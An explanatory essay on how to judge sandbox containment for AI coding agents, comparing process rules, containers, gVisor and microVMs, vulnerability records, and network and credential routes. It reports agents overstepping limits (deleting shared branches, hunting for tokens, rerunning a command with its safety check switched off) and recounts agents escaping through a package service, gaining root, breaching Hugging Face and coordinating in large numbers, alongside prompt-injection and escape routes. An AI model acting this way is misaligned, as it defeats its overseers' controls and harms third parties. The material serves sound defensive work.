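# How to judge the containment strength of sandboxes for AI agents

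## What is an agent sandbox, and what is it meant to stop?

An AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on a real computer. It reads files, writes code, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, often with nobody watching. A sandbox is the set of enforced technical limits on what an agent's commands can read, change and contact, and how much of the computer's resources they can use. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) notes that AI researchers also use the word for simulators, digital twins and supervised trials. The meaning relevant to containment comes from computer security, where a sandbox restricts the permissions of an untrusted program.

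### One bug, one agent, one laptop

Suppose a developer asks an agent on her laptop to fix a bug in her company's web application. The agent reads the bug report and the source code, downloads some packages (bundles of other people's code) from a public registry, and runs the tests until they pass. It then sends the fix to the team's shared code repository, for which it has an access token that works like a password. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for agents, notes that a single task may install packages, run tests or fetch web content dozens of times a minute.

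Without a sandbox, all those commands run with the developer's own permissions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists what this exposes on a typical developer's machine: the keys that log her in to other computers, files full of access tokens, the company's source code, and start-up files that run automatically. An altered start-up file can do harm long after the bug is fixed. The repository token also lets the agent reach code beyond the laptop that the whole team depends on.

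Some of this has already happened, without anyone attacking the agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three cases from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live production database.

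### The parts of the boundary

The laptop is the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs. The kernel is the core of the host's operating system and controls everything that runs on the machine. To open a file or a network connection, a program must send the kernel a request, called a system call, which the kernel can grant or refuse. This makes the kernel a natural place to enforce a limit, but also part of the attack surface, meaning the code outside the sandbox that a program inside can reach and might exploit.

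Sandboxes differ in how much of the host's kernel the agent can reach. A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the machine. A userspace kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that handles most of the agent's system calls in place of the host kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, separated from the host by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

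The sandbox's boundary also covers the network. Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress, and an allowlist is a list of the only destinations the sandbox may contact. An escape occurs when the agent reaches something outside the sandbox that the limits should have kept from it, whether on the laptop or on a remote server.

These two halves protect different things. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) separates a "south" boundary, between the sandbox and its host, from a "north" boundary, between the sandbox and every other machine. For the bug-fixing agent, the south boundary protects the developer's keys and personal files. The north boundary protects the source code and the token, which are already inside the sandbox, and also protects outsiders from the agent. A sandbox can be strong at one boundary and weak at the other. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and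 Schroeder, 1975) uses the term "confinement" for the northern problem, which is to let a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. Complete isolation, with no flow of information at all, would be simpler, but the agent could then neither download a package nor deliver the fix.

### Three sources of danger

The first source is honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what a command will affect or does more than anyone asked. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent met a login error during a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens that might work. Anthropic counts such overeagerness separately from misunderstanding, but the two are much the same for a sandbox because in neither case is anyone looking for its weak points. The problem is not rare. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi,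 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

The second risk is prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, so an outsider can plant instructions in something the agent will read, such as a bug report if strangers can file one. NVIDIA also lists repositories, proposed code changes, project histories and the instruction files that agents load at the start. An agent that follows the planted instructions is working for the outsider, with the developer's token. In August, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, described being more worried about prompt injection than about accidents.

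The third source is an agent that looks for a way out, either because it pursues a goal of its own or because the sandbox prevents it from reaching the goal it was given. Anthropic wrote in its auto mode post that it was not seeing misaligned models of the first kind in practice at the time. There is more evidence of the second kind. The same post describes an agent that retried a deployment command with the safety check switched off after the command failed that check. Later in 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, observes that the same knowledge of tools and surroundings that makes an agent useful also enables it to escape if its goals are misaligned or someone subverts its instructions.

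### Strong against whom?

A sandbox might let the bug-fixing agent write only inside the project folder, while leaving reading and the network open and relying on the laptop's own kernel. If the agent mistakenly tries to delete the developer's home directory, the kernel blocks the attempt every time. This is strong containment against accidents on the laptop, but it doesn't protect the branches on the shared server, which the agent can still delete with the token. It's also close to useless against a planted instruction to copy the developer's keys to a stranger's website, because the sandbox allows both reading and sending. An agent trying to escape can also probe the kernel itself for a flaw.

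So the strength of a sandbox can only be judged against a threat model, which states who or what must be contained, what abilities they have, and what must be protected. Containment strength is how well a sandbox prevents a specified attacker from causing a specified kind of harm outside it.

The first and third dangers differ in how the dangerous command gets chosen. Mistakes happen during ordinary work, which hardly ever touches an obscure kernel flaw. An agent that wants to escape will try things no bug fix requires, and it has to succeed only once. A year of trouble-free bug fixing is therefore good evidence about the risk of accidents but very poor evidence about the risk from an agent determined to escape.

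*Sandlock*'s threat model explicitly trusts the host kernel and puts kernel vulnerabilities out of scope, along with side channels (leaks through timing and other indirect signals) and deliberate exhaustion of the machine's shared resources. That is a defensible position for a tool that has to start quickly and often, but claims about its strength don't cover attacks that exploit kernel vulnerabilities. Criticism of designs that guard only against accidents is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, found that commercial systems of the day assumed a benign environment, and that their controls were there "to contain accidents or errors".

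The distinction between mistakes, attackers and scheming models matters when a limit has gaps, as most do, because the three differ greatly in how likely they are to get through one. Anyone judging an existing sandbox therefore has to ask which of the three its evidence covers. Prasakis thinks the cause of the agent's hostility is immaterial, and treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox. Designing for the worst case in this way is sensible, and the cause doesn't matter where a limit removes access completely. If a credential never enters the sandbox, for example, no mistake, attacker or scheming model can leak it from there, a point Willison quotes with approval from Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes.

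### Requests, approvals and limits

A sandbox is one of several ways to restrain an agent. The easiest is a written instruction, such as "do not touch the production database". An instruction influences what the model does but guarantees nothing, since the model may misread it or text planted by an attacker may override it. InfoQ (2026) summarises Anthropic's approach as putting the hard boundary in the agent's environment instead.

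Permission prompts look stronger than they are because a person must approve each command. Claude Code users accept about 93% of them, though most of those requests may well have been harmless. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14*, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it, while an automatic classifier, a second model that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. These numbers are second-hand, and they come from a study by a company with a classifier to promote, but the human check would still be weak even after a generous correction.

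The classifier isn't a boundary either, since the remaining 11% got through, as Willison noted. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, the miss rate was 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Worse, an attacker may keep rewording a planted instruction until it passes.

Checks on commands also fall short because a command's text doesn't show everything it will do. When the agent asks to run the tests, the prompt shows a harmless request, but what happens next depends on the code in the test files and newly installed packages, some written by the agent and some by strangers. According to NVIDIA's guidance, once control passes to another process, the application that approved the command can no longer monitor or stop what that process does. Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. Rashidi reports a study of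 1,709 such lists from GitHub in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

Limits in the operating system apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. They also reduce the number of permission prompts. Claude Code's sandbox allows writes in the project folder and denies network access by default, and InfoQ reports Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts. But each new capability has to be configured, and a developer whose package downloads keep failing will be tempted to open the network to everything. If the sandbox asks the user for an exception whenever it blocks something, its protection can end up depending on permission prompts again. For that reason, NVIDIA recommends that organisations block access to the most sensitive files in a way no individual approval can override.

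In Prasakis's survey, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran a sandbox. He recruited them largely through his own professional network and university forums and calls the result anecdotal, which seems right. The risk when an agent runs with no sandbox is the floor. The ceiling is the strongest containment technically achievable for a given task, together with the risk that remains under it. Placing a product between the two requires a reference standard, which is a fixed measure such as a set of required controls, a graded scale or a test.

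### The reference monitor

Anderson's report contains an early standard of this kind. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. A dangerous user would therefore already have a valid account and be able to run arbitrary code, as the bug-fixing agent does.

The report's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each program or user, a column for each thing worth protecting, and the permitted actions in the cells. The agent's row might let it read and write in the project folder, download from the package registry and add to one branch of the repository, but give it no access to login keys. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism,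 that it run on every access, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely.

He then applied them to a real system, the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer. The computer's hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. If one counted the operating system itself as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also repeatedly broken into the system.

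The bug-fixing agent can fail the same three requirements:

- **It runs on every access.** Saltzer and Schroeder's article calls this complete mediation. A check inside the agent's file-editing tool fails it, because the test suite can open the same file without going through the tool. A kernel-level check covers both routes. Even then, NVIDIA warns, helper programs that the agent's configuration launches often run outside the sandbox. Complete mediation also casts doubt on remembered approvals: a developer who allowed one upload this morning has not considered the one this afternoon.
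- **Nobody can tamper with it.** The agent needs to write in the project folder, and that folder may hold the settings that define its permissions. If the agent can edit them, it can loosen its own limits. NVIDIA would bar it from every such file, wherever the file is, with no option for the user to approve a change.
- **It is small enough to verify.** This is where a sandbox on the host's kernel has most trouble. A short list of rules is easy to read, but the list is only as reliable as the kernel that enforces it, and modern kernels dwarf GCOS III.

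A monitor could meet all three requirements and still enforce a poorly chosen list of permissions. The list should follow the principle of least privilege, described in Saltzer and Schroeder's article, which gives every program only the permissions its job requires. The developer's token probably gives access to every repository she can use, but the bug fix requires access to only one branch of one repository, for about an hour, without permission to delete anything. Better still, a program outside the sandbox could hold the token and attach it to approved requests, so that the agent never has it.

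Writing such a list is difficult because nobody knows beforehand which commands the agent will generate. *Sandlock* points out that the safe policy often depends on facts that emerge only during the work. Rashidi adds that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumes an honest policy author, and that none addresses mistakes in writing the policy. Even a careful list can allow some harm. If a planted instruction leads the agent to write a security hole into the fix and send it to the permitted branch, the reference monitor will not block it, because the developer had authorised every access involved.

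## How well do different sandboxes separate the agent's code from the host machine?

The kernel on the developer's laptop is far too large for anyone to verify, so containment depends a good deal on how much of it the agent's code can reach. When the tests for the bug fix run, they usually open files in the project folder, but a newly installed package might contain a line that tries to open the developer's login key. The sandbox's design determines what happens to that system call.

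### Rules on an ordinary process

In the lightest design, the agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the laptop, and the host's kernel applies extra rules to them. On Linux, a process can use Landlock to give up access to parts of the file system, and every program it starts inherits the restriction. Linux also has seccomp, which limits the kinds of system call the kernel accepts from a process. Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, gives a process its own view of the file system, which can leave out the login key. On macOS, the kernel enforces a Seatbelt policy. Prasakis counts the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among the products that rely on the operating system or a language runtime instead of a virtual machine, so most people who sandbox a coding agent probably use something of this kind.

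The host's kernel handles the entire call. It checks the request against the rules and denies access to the key, though it would allow access to a project file. The package can get the key only if the rules have a gap or if there is a bug in a part of the kernel that the rules still let it use.

The design adds very little delay. *Sandlock*, which works this way, is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds and cause almost no slowdown afterwards, and it needs no administrator rights. For a single Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds, a slow start could easily take longer than the command itself.

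### A container

In a container, the agent's processes have their own files, process list and network interfaces. A program called a container runtime, most often runc, sets these up and then starts the agent's commands in the container. The call for the login key again goes to the host's kernel, but the kernel looks for the file in the container's own file tree. It reports that the file doesn't exist, unless somebody has shared the home directory with the container.

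An attacker can escape a container through a kernel bug, as before, or through an error in the runtime. The runtime has high privileges on the host while it builds the private view, so an error then can give the container access to part of the host. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel bug affects more than one sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites this in explaining why its own agent sandbox uses microVMs. Ordinary programs run at close to full speed in a container, but the developer has to build and store an image (a packaged file system) for the agent, which is a lot of setup for one short command.

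A container may not be stronger than a well-written set of rules on an ordinary process. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs, but he finds Seatbelt hard to rank because it shares the host's kernel, but that kernel enforces an explicit policy. He leaves the comparison to later research because the answer depends on the threat model. A strict policy that exposes few kernel functions may well give an attacker fewer ways to attack the kernel than a container that permits most of them.

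### A userspace kernel

In gVisor, the Sentry, a partial reimplementation of Linux written in Go, answers the agent's system calls. When the package tries to read the login key, the Sentry looks for it among the sandbox's files, doesn't find it, and returns an error. The Sentry handles many calls like this without passing anything to the host. When it needs something from the host, such as the contents of a project file, it makes its own system call, and a seccomp filter limits which calls it can make.

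METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, runs agents in several kinds of sandbox. Its *Isolation Levels* explains that an exploit written for the host's kernel hits the Sentry, gVisor's reimplementation of the kernel, instead. The attacker would first need a flaw that gives control of the Sentry, then a second flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can still reach. A single bug could conceivably be enough if it made the Sentry misuse a system call that the filter allows.

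gVisor's extra layer slows some operations and breaks some programs. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of healthcare agents, reports a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and an overhead of about 20 to 40% for sequential file reads. Neither mattered much there, because each reply from the language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. The overhead would matter more for a coding agent that compiles a large project, because it reads thousands of files between replies. gVisor also lacks some Linux features, including io_uring, a fast input and output interface that a few databases use. Build tools can depend on such features too, and the dependency may go unnoticed until a build fails.

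### A microVM

In a microVM, the package's call goes to the sandbox's own Linux kernel. This guest kernel searches its virtual disk and finds no login key. To read a file that does exist, it sends a request to the virtual disk. A program on the host called a virtual machine monitor, such as Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor, emulates that disk. The processor's virtualization hardware confines the guest to its own memory. On Linux, a component of the host's kernel called KVM controls that hardware and handles what the hardware can't handle alone.

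An attacker normally has to take over the guest kernel and then find a flaw in the monitor, in KVM or in some other helper on the host. These two layers of defence can fail separately. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24834* (2026) describes a flaw in Kata Containers, which runs each container in its own small virtual machine. Code in the container could gain full control of the guest, but on current understanding the host and its other virtual machines remained safe. Some products let the agent's code run as root, the administrator account, inside the guest. The guest kernel is then little obstacle to an attacker, so the host's safety depends on the boundary around the virtual machine.

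That boundary includes any convenience features the host provides to the guest, such as file sharing. Another Kata flaw, published in August 2026, let an attacker with root in the guest gain root on the host through the component that shares files between them. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) lists its severity as 9.2 out of 10. File sharing is hard to give up in a coding sandbox because the developer wants the repaired files back.

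The other drawbacks are mostly practical. METR's Kata sandboxes can't run 32-bit programs, and the first start from a large image on a new machine can take a few minutes. They can also be slow at launching programs. One loop managed about 35 launches a second under METR's tighter network settings and about 410 under the open one. Only the tighter settings make every launch wait until the system has recorded it, so the monitoring causes most of the delay and the virtual machine itself is fairly quick. *Tracekit Box* describes Firecracker as the strongest isolation that still started fast enough to give every job its own machine. The lack of graphics processors is a harder problem. None of METR's hardened options, including Kata, can pass one through to the agent, so a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container.

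### Five products on one server

The four designs suggest an order of strength, but products built on the same design can differ. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov's *AI Code Sandboxes* compared five products at their default settings on a single rented server running Linux kernel 6.8. Its threat model is a single operator who runs untrusted code, such as Python written by an agent, on infrastructure the operator trusts.

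The five products cover three of the four designs. Arrakis, e2b and microsandbox are microVMs, built on Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and libkrun respectively. gVisor is a userspace kernel whose engine is runsc. Daytona uses containers run by runc.

| Product | Design | Distinct system calls observed, light / heavy work | System calls permitted by the filter | Exploit primitives reachable, out of 14 | Host details leaked, over 28 probes |
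|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | microVM | 5 / 8 | filter on 32 of 33 threads, size not determined | 12 | 1 |
| e2b | microVM | 13 / 13 | 55 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | microVM | 22 / 25 | no filter | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | userspace kernel | 33 / 41 | 84 | 5 | 2 |
| Daytona | container | 57 / 62 | no filter | 11 | 10 |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured the observed calls by running two small jobs a hundred times each in every product and recording which kinds of system call reached the host's kernel from the process they traced. The light job prints a line of text, and the heavy one loads Python's data libraries. The results match the designs, since a microVM's guest kernel handles nearly all of the program's calls, while a container passes them straight to the host.

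The filter column gives the maximum number of system calls that the host's kernel would accept from the sandbox's host-side process if an attacker took it over. Firecracker allows 55 and gVisor allows 84, both small fractions of what Linux offers. Libkrun has no filter, so an attacker who took over its monitor could try any system call.

### What an attacker could call on

For the column on exploit primitives, Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested which of 14 kernel features responded to code inside the sandbox. They chose nine system calls, three devices and two sensitive files, each linked to a family of past exploits. A response shows that the code can reach the feature, but whether an attack on it would succeed depends on the kernel version and other defences.

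Arrakis used the fewest kinds of system call in ordinary work but exposed the most primitives. Both can be true because ordinary tasks, such as printing text and loading libraries, don't use the obscure features that exploits rely on. One of the primitives in arrakis is a working KVM device inside the guest, which the agent's code could use to start its own virtual machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed that the device was live with three read-only queries and did not test it further.

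The counts are harder to compare across designs than they look in the table. Microsandbox and Daytona both score 11, but that doesn't make them equally risky. In Daytona, the code behind each primitive belongs to the host's kernel. In a microVM such as Microsandbox, much of it must belong to the guest's kernel, since Andronchik and Lokhmakov write that success depends on the version running in the guest. An attacker who exploits that code controls the guest but still has to escape to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also attribute some of the low scores to filters on the host, though their explanation of how these filters combine with the guest's kernel isn't entirely clear.

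METR warns that gVisor can be misleading in a similar way. Several interfaces that a container would lock look open from inside gVisor, but they are imitations that give no access to the host. METR advises scoring escapes by whether the agent reached the host, regardless of how dangerous an interface looks.

Daytona's row probably makes ordinary Docker containers look weaker than they are, though perhaps not by much. Daytona starts its containers in Docker's "privileged" mode, which turns off Docker's usual system-call filter, but even that filter permits 361 system calls unconditionally. Privileged mode also helps to explain why an operator can't add five of the seven hardening layers that the study covers. Prasakis notes that Daytona moved its code into private repositories in June 2026, so the row may also be out of date for Daytona itself.

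### What the sandbox reveals about its host

A sandbox can also leak information about the host even when no code escapes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 probes in each product to read details such as the processor's name, the amount of memory and the disk's serial number, then compared the results with the host's real values. The probes revealed nothing about the host in E2b and microsandbox. Arrakis revealed the processor's name, gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the name of its hardware model, and Daytona revealed ten details.

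gVisor therefore has the fewest reachable primitives of the five and leaks more than any of the microVMs. The reason lies in how each design answers a question about the machine. A guest kernel describes the virtual hardware it runs on, so the truth about the host hardly ever comes up. The Sentry has to invent an answer for every such file, and for two of them nobody had written the code. Arrakis's single leak comes from a setting that the operator can change. Most of Daytona's ten come with the design, because a container that shares the host's kernel naturally sees that kernel's version and much of its hardware. The figure of ten isn't quite fixed either, as one of the disk probes gave a different result in an earlier run.

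None of these leaks lets an agent act on the host, but they help an attacker prepare. An attacker can use the kernel version and microcode revision to work out which patches the machine lacks, and a disk serial number to recognize the same server later. For the developer with the laptop, two leaked hardware facts matter far less than a reachable flaw in her kernel, so on this evidence I would not count gVisor's two leaks against it.

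### Two years of published vulnerabilities

A short list of system calls or a clean set of probes does not show how many bugs the remaining code contains. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore searched public records for vulnerabilities published between 20 May 2024 and 20 May 2026 and found 11 in the five engines.

| Engine | Published | Escape to the host | Leak of host data | Escalation within the sandbox |
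|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| runc | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

All four runc flaws are escapes, though one is limited. Three of them became public together in November 2025 and concern how runc builds the container's private view, the high-privilege step described above. This weakness is old, and 13 of the 16 vulnerabilities ever published for runc were escapes. gVisor's only published escape, in 2018, came from a gap in its system-call filter.

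The study counts a microVM flaw as escape-class if it could help an attacker cross to the host, even when nobody has published a complete attack. Firecracker had two such flaws in 2026, one in a virtual device and one in the helper that locks Firecracker down. The second allowed changes to files on the host. Cloud Hypervisor's flaw was in its virtual disk and affected the default configuration, and the project warns of a full escape in its advisory. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call these the first escape-class advisories for either engine. That is slightly overstated for Firecracker, because their own history of the engine includes a potential escape from before 2021.

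The device flaw in Firecracker is also narrower than the table implies. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), it affects an optional way of connecting virtual devices, and the default is safe. An attacker needs root in the guest, and running code on the host takes further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. AWS develops Firecracker and has a reason to play down the flaw, but anyone can check whether the option is on. Even so, Firecracker shows the limits of a small attack surface. Its filter is the tightest in the study, but it couldn't prevent either flaw because both were in Firecracker's own code.

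The host's Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same two years. An agent in a container can try to exploit any of them that an ordinary program can trigger, whereas an agent in a microVM mostly interacts with its own guest kernel and an agent under gVisor mostly interacts with the Sentry. The total overstates the danger to any one server, since many of the flaws involve hardware or features that the server doesn't use. But it is still far larger than the 11 in the engines, and it is the strongest argument for keeping the agent away from the host's kernel.

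### A sixteen-year-old hole in KVM

A flaw in the host's kernel can let code escape a microVM even if the monitor has no flaw. Januscape, a vulnerability in KVM, lets a guest break out to the host or crash it on both Intel and AMD processors. KVM is part of the host's kernel, and all of these microVMs rely on it when they run on Linux. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) dates the bug to 2010. It became public about six weeks after the date on Andronchik and Lokhmakov's paper, in which they write that a flaw in the host's kernel allows an escape only if the monitor also has a flaw.

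The public demonstration of the Januscape attack crashes the host, according to Arnold (2026), *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, on the Ubuntu blog. The discoverer also reports a private version that runs code on the host (VirtFusion, *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*). The attack requires root in the guest virtual machine and a host that lets guests start virtual machines of their own (University of Michigan, *Januscape Linux flaw*).

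Arrakis met both conditions by default when Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested it. The KVM device they had found seemed minor in May, but by July it was clear that a guest on an unrepaired host could attempt this escape only if it had that device. The flaw is in the Linux kernel and isn't listed against Cloud Hypervisor or Firecracker, so a count of flaws by engine would miss it. Judging a microVM's containment therefore requires checking the host kernel's record as well as the monitor's.

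### When nobody has looked

Libkrun has no published vulnerabilities, in the two-year window or before it, but this doesn't show that it is the safest of the five engines. The number of published vulnerabilities depends on how many flaws the code contains, what share of them people find, and what share of those get a public entry. If hardly anyone looks for flaws, the number will be close to zero however many there are.

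Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the most likely reason libkrun has no published vulnerabilities is that few people have looked for them. Its engine has about 72,000 lines of code, compared with 85,000 for Firecracker, which has had five published vulnerabilities. But libkrun has far fewer followers on GitHub, no publicly visible automated bug testing, and no academic study of its security that they could find. They therefore leave it out of their ranking on this measure and treat its remaining flaws as unmeasured. I think that's right, because the lack of research and of published vulnerabilities is not evidence that libkrun is either safe or dangerous.

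By the same reasoning, gVisor should be judged less harshly for its three entries, which are more than either Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor has. A longer list can mean that more people have looked for flaws, and two of gVisor's three entries came from academics who had examined its networking code.

### Who keeps searching

Evidence of a continuing search for bugs is more useful than a low count of known bugs. One common search method is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for signs of fuzzing in each engine's public code.

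gVisor and the Linux kernel have fuzzers that run continuously and publish what they find. Runc has two narrow ones, which an outside service runs. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 but only checks that they compile. One of the 18 covers the virtual disk, where the escape-class flaw of 2026 was, and a security auditor from the Qubes OS project found that flaw by hand. Running the fuzzer might have caught it earlier. Firecracker and libkrun have no public fuzzer at all. For Firecracker this contradicted what the researchers had expected, though AWS very likely runs its own in private.

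They also traced five of the published flaws in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor back to their fixes and found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. This is weaker evidence against fuzzing than it looks, because the sample leaves out fuzzing's successes. gVisor's developers often fix a bug months before it gets a public entry, and a bug that the fuzzer catches early may never get one. Januscape is a better reason for caution, because this KVM bug lasted sixteen years even though the Linux kernel has one of the largest fuzzing efforts anywhere.

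No microVM in the study has a continuous public fuzzer, so a buyer has to choose between a hardware-backed boundary and code that is continuously fuzzed in public. Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't compute a total score, but gVisor is the only product they pass without reservations on resistance to escape. Their rule for a clear pass requires two years without a published escape, plus either continuous fuzzing or a tight filter. I find the result plausible for gVisor but wouldn't read it as proof that microVMs are weaker, because the rule doesn't count the hardware boundary itself and a product can lose its clear pass over one flaw in an optional feature.

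### Outside the study

This study measures how much an attacker could reach and how well others have searched it. It included no escape attempts, so it doesn't show how often a model would get out. It covers each product only as it was in May 2026, with default settings, on one server.

The study leaves out several kinds of attack. It doesn't cover hardware side channels, although Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite work by Weissman and colleagues (2023), who found one that worked between Firecracker microVMs but not on the bare machine. It also doesn't cover shared tenancy, where several customers' sandboxes run on one server and one customer might attack another. Both omissions are tolerable for a developer alone on her laptop, but they are serious for a company that sells sandboxes to strangers, which can't simply apply the results to its own service. The study also omits attacks on the software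 that starts and manages the sandboxes, and the researchers leave network controls and credential handling for a later study.

None of the five products tested uses the lightest sandbox design, which places rules on an ordinary process. This omission affects most coding agents. None of the tests ran on a Mac, either. The results therefore include no figures for comparing Claude Code's built-in sandbox with a microVM.

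## What can the agent still reach through networks, credentials and trusted software?

Suppose the developer moves her bug-fixing agent into a flawless microVM. The agent's code can no longer reach the laptop's kernel, but it still downloads packages over the network and still has the token for the team's repository. The repaired files go back to the laptop, where her editor opens them. If the agent searches the web, the search may run on the model provider's servers, where her limits don't apply. She left these routes open because the job needs them, and stronger isolation from the host doesn't restrict any of them.

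### Two attacks on three sandboxes

In July 2026 Red Hat, which sells software for running containers, tested a microVM and a network filter separately and together. It ran three copies of the same coding agent with the same model and varied only the protection. The first ran in a Kata microVM with no filter on its traffic. The second ran in an ordinary container under OpenShell, an NVIDIA sandbox that applies kernel rules to the agent's processes and sends their traffic through a proxy, which relays or refuses each request. The third ran under OpenShell inside a microVM.

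The first attack imitated a successful prompt injection. A command read the agent's environment variables and sent them to a server standing in for the attacker's. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and they often include tokens. The second attack used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to change a file that another container on the same machine would read.

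| Attack | MicroVM alone | Egress filter alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send secrets to another server | secrets leaked | blocked | blocked |
| Exploit a flaw in the shared kernel | blocked | succeeded | blocked |

A microVM passes web requests through as ordinary traffic, without restricting where they go. The filter had a rule restricting destinations, but it ran on the same kernel as the attacking code, and the flaw was in that kernel.

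Red Hat sells the microVM product in this test and recommends the combination. For each barrier, it also chose one attack that the barrier was bound to miss, so the pattern in the table comes partly from the choice of attacks. It ran the commands directly instead of using a prompt injection to make a model run them. That is a fair way to test barriers, but it doesn't show how often an injection would succeed. The label "host compromised" slightly overstates the second result, in which the attack altered a harmless marker file. The basic finding still looks sound because it follows from how the two barriers work, and Red Hat published its scripts so others can repeat the test.

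However, the filter's policy was easy to enforce because it allowed only one destination, the server that ran the model. The bug-fixing agent could not have installed any packages under that policy.

### A package service with internet access

A common compromise is to let the sandbox contact only an internal package service, which fetches packages from the public registries and keeps copies. OpenAI's research containers had this kind of setup when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

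According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines and that could reach the internet. Artifactory failed as a boundary when the agents found previously unknown flaws in it and got it to make requests on their behalf.

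Once outside, the agents collected tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the web. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories.

On 8 July, the agents reached the public internet through Artifactory, a destination they were permitted to contact, without needing to escape their containers. The next day, two agents separately gained root access on the virtual machine beneath their containers. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out only by going through Artifactory.

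An allowlist entry can therefore let an agent reach other systems through the service it allows. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) draws this rule from the incident and notes that people usually judge an entry by what data could leave through it. They also need to check what the service can contact, and whether a client could make it do so through a flaw or an ordinary feature. OpenAI's revised policy bars high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access.

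GitLab's remedies include blocking the parts of a package service that no installer uses and letting the service connect only to the registries it serves. The incident suggests that restricting connections is more valuable. In late June, agents took administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable routes and narrowed the requests that agents could make. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Blocking routes protects against known flaws. A firewall that lets the service contact only a few registries would still limit an agent that had taken over the service, unless the agent could also change the firewall.

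### What 1,200 agents did with a shared service

OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. For the investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did.

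The permissions needed to install packages were enough for agents to communicate through Artifactory. METR believes Artifactory's designers did not aim to stop users from communicating. Agents first noticed each other because the service showed which files others had fetched. A shared store can therefore link sandboxes even if agents only download from it, as long as one agent can see traces of another's downloads.

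A weak boundary becomes much weaker when agents can share what they find. If one agent in a thousand finds a way out and can post it where the others look, the others don't have to find it themselves. METR describes agents reaching milestones together that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group. An estimate of containment strength that assumes each agent's attempt is independent would therefore badly understate the risk.

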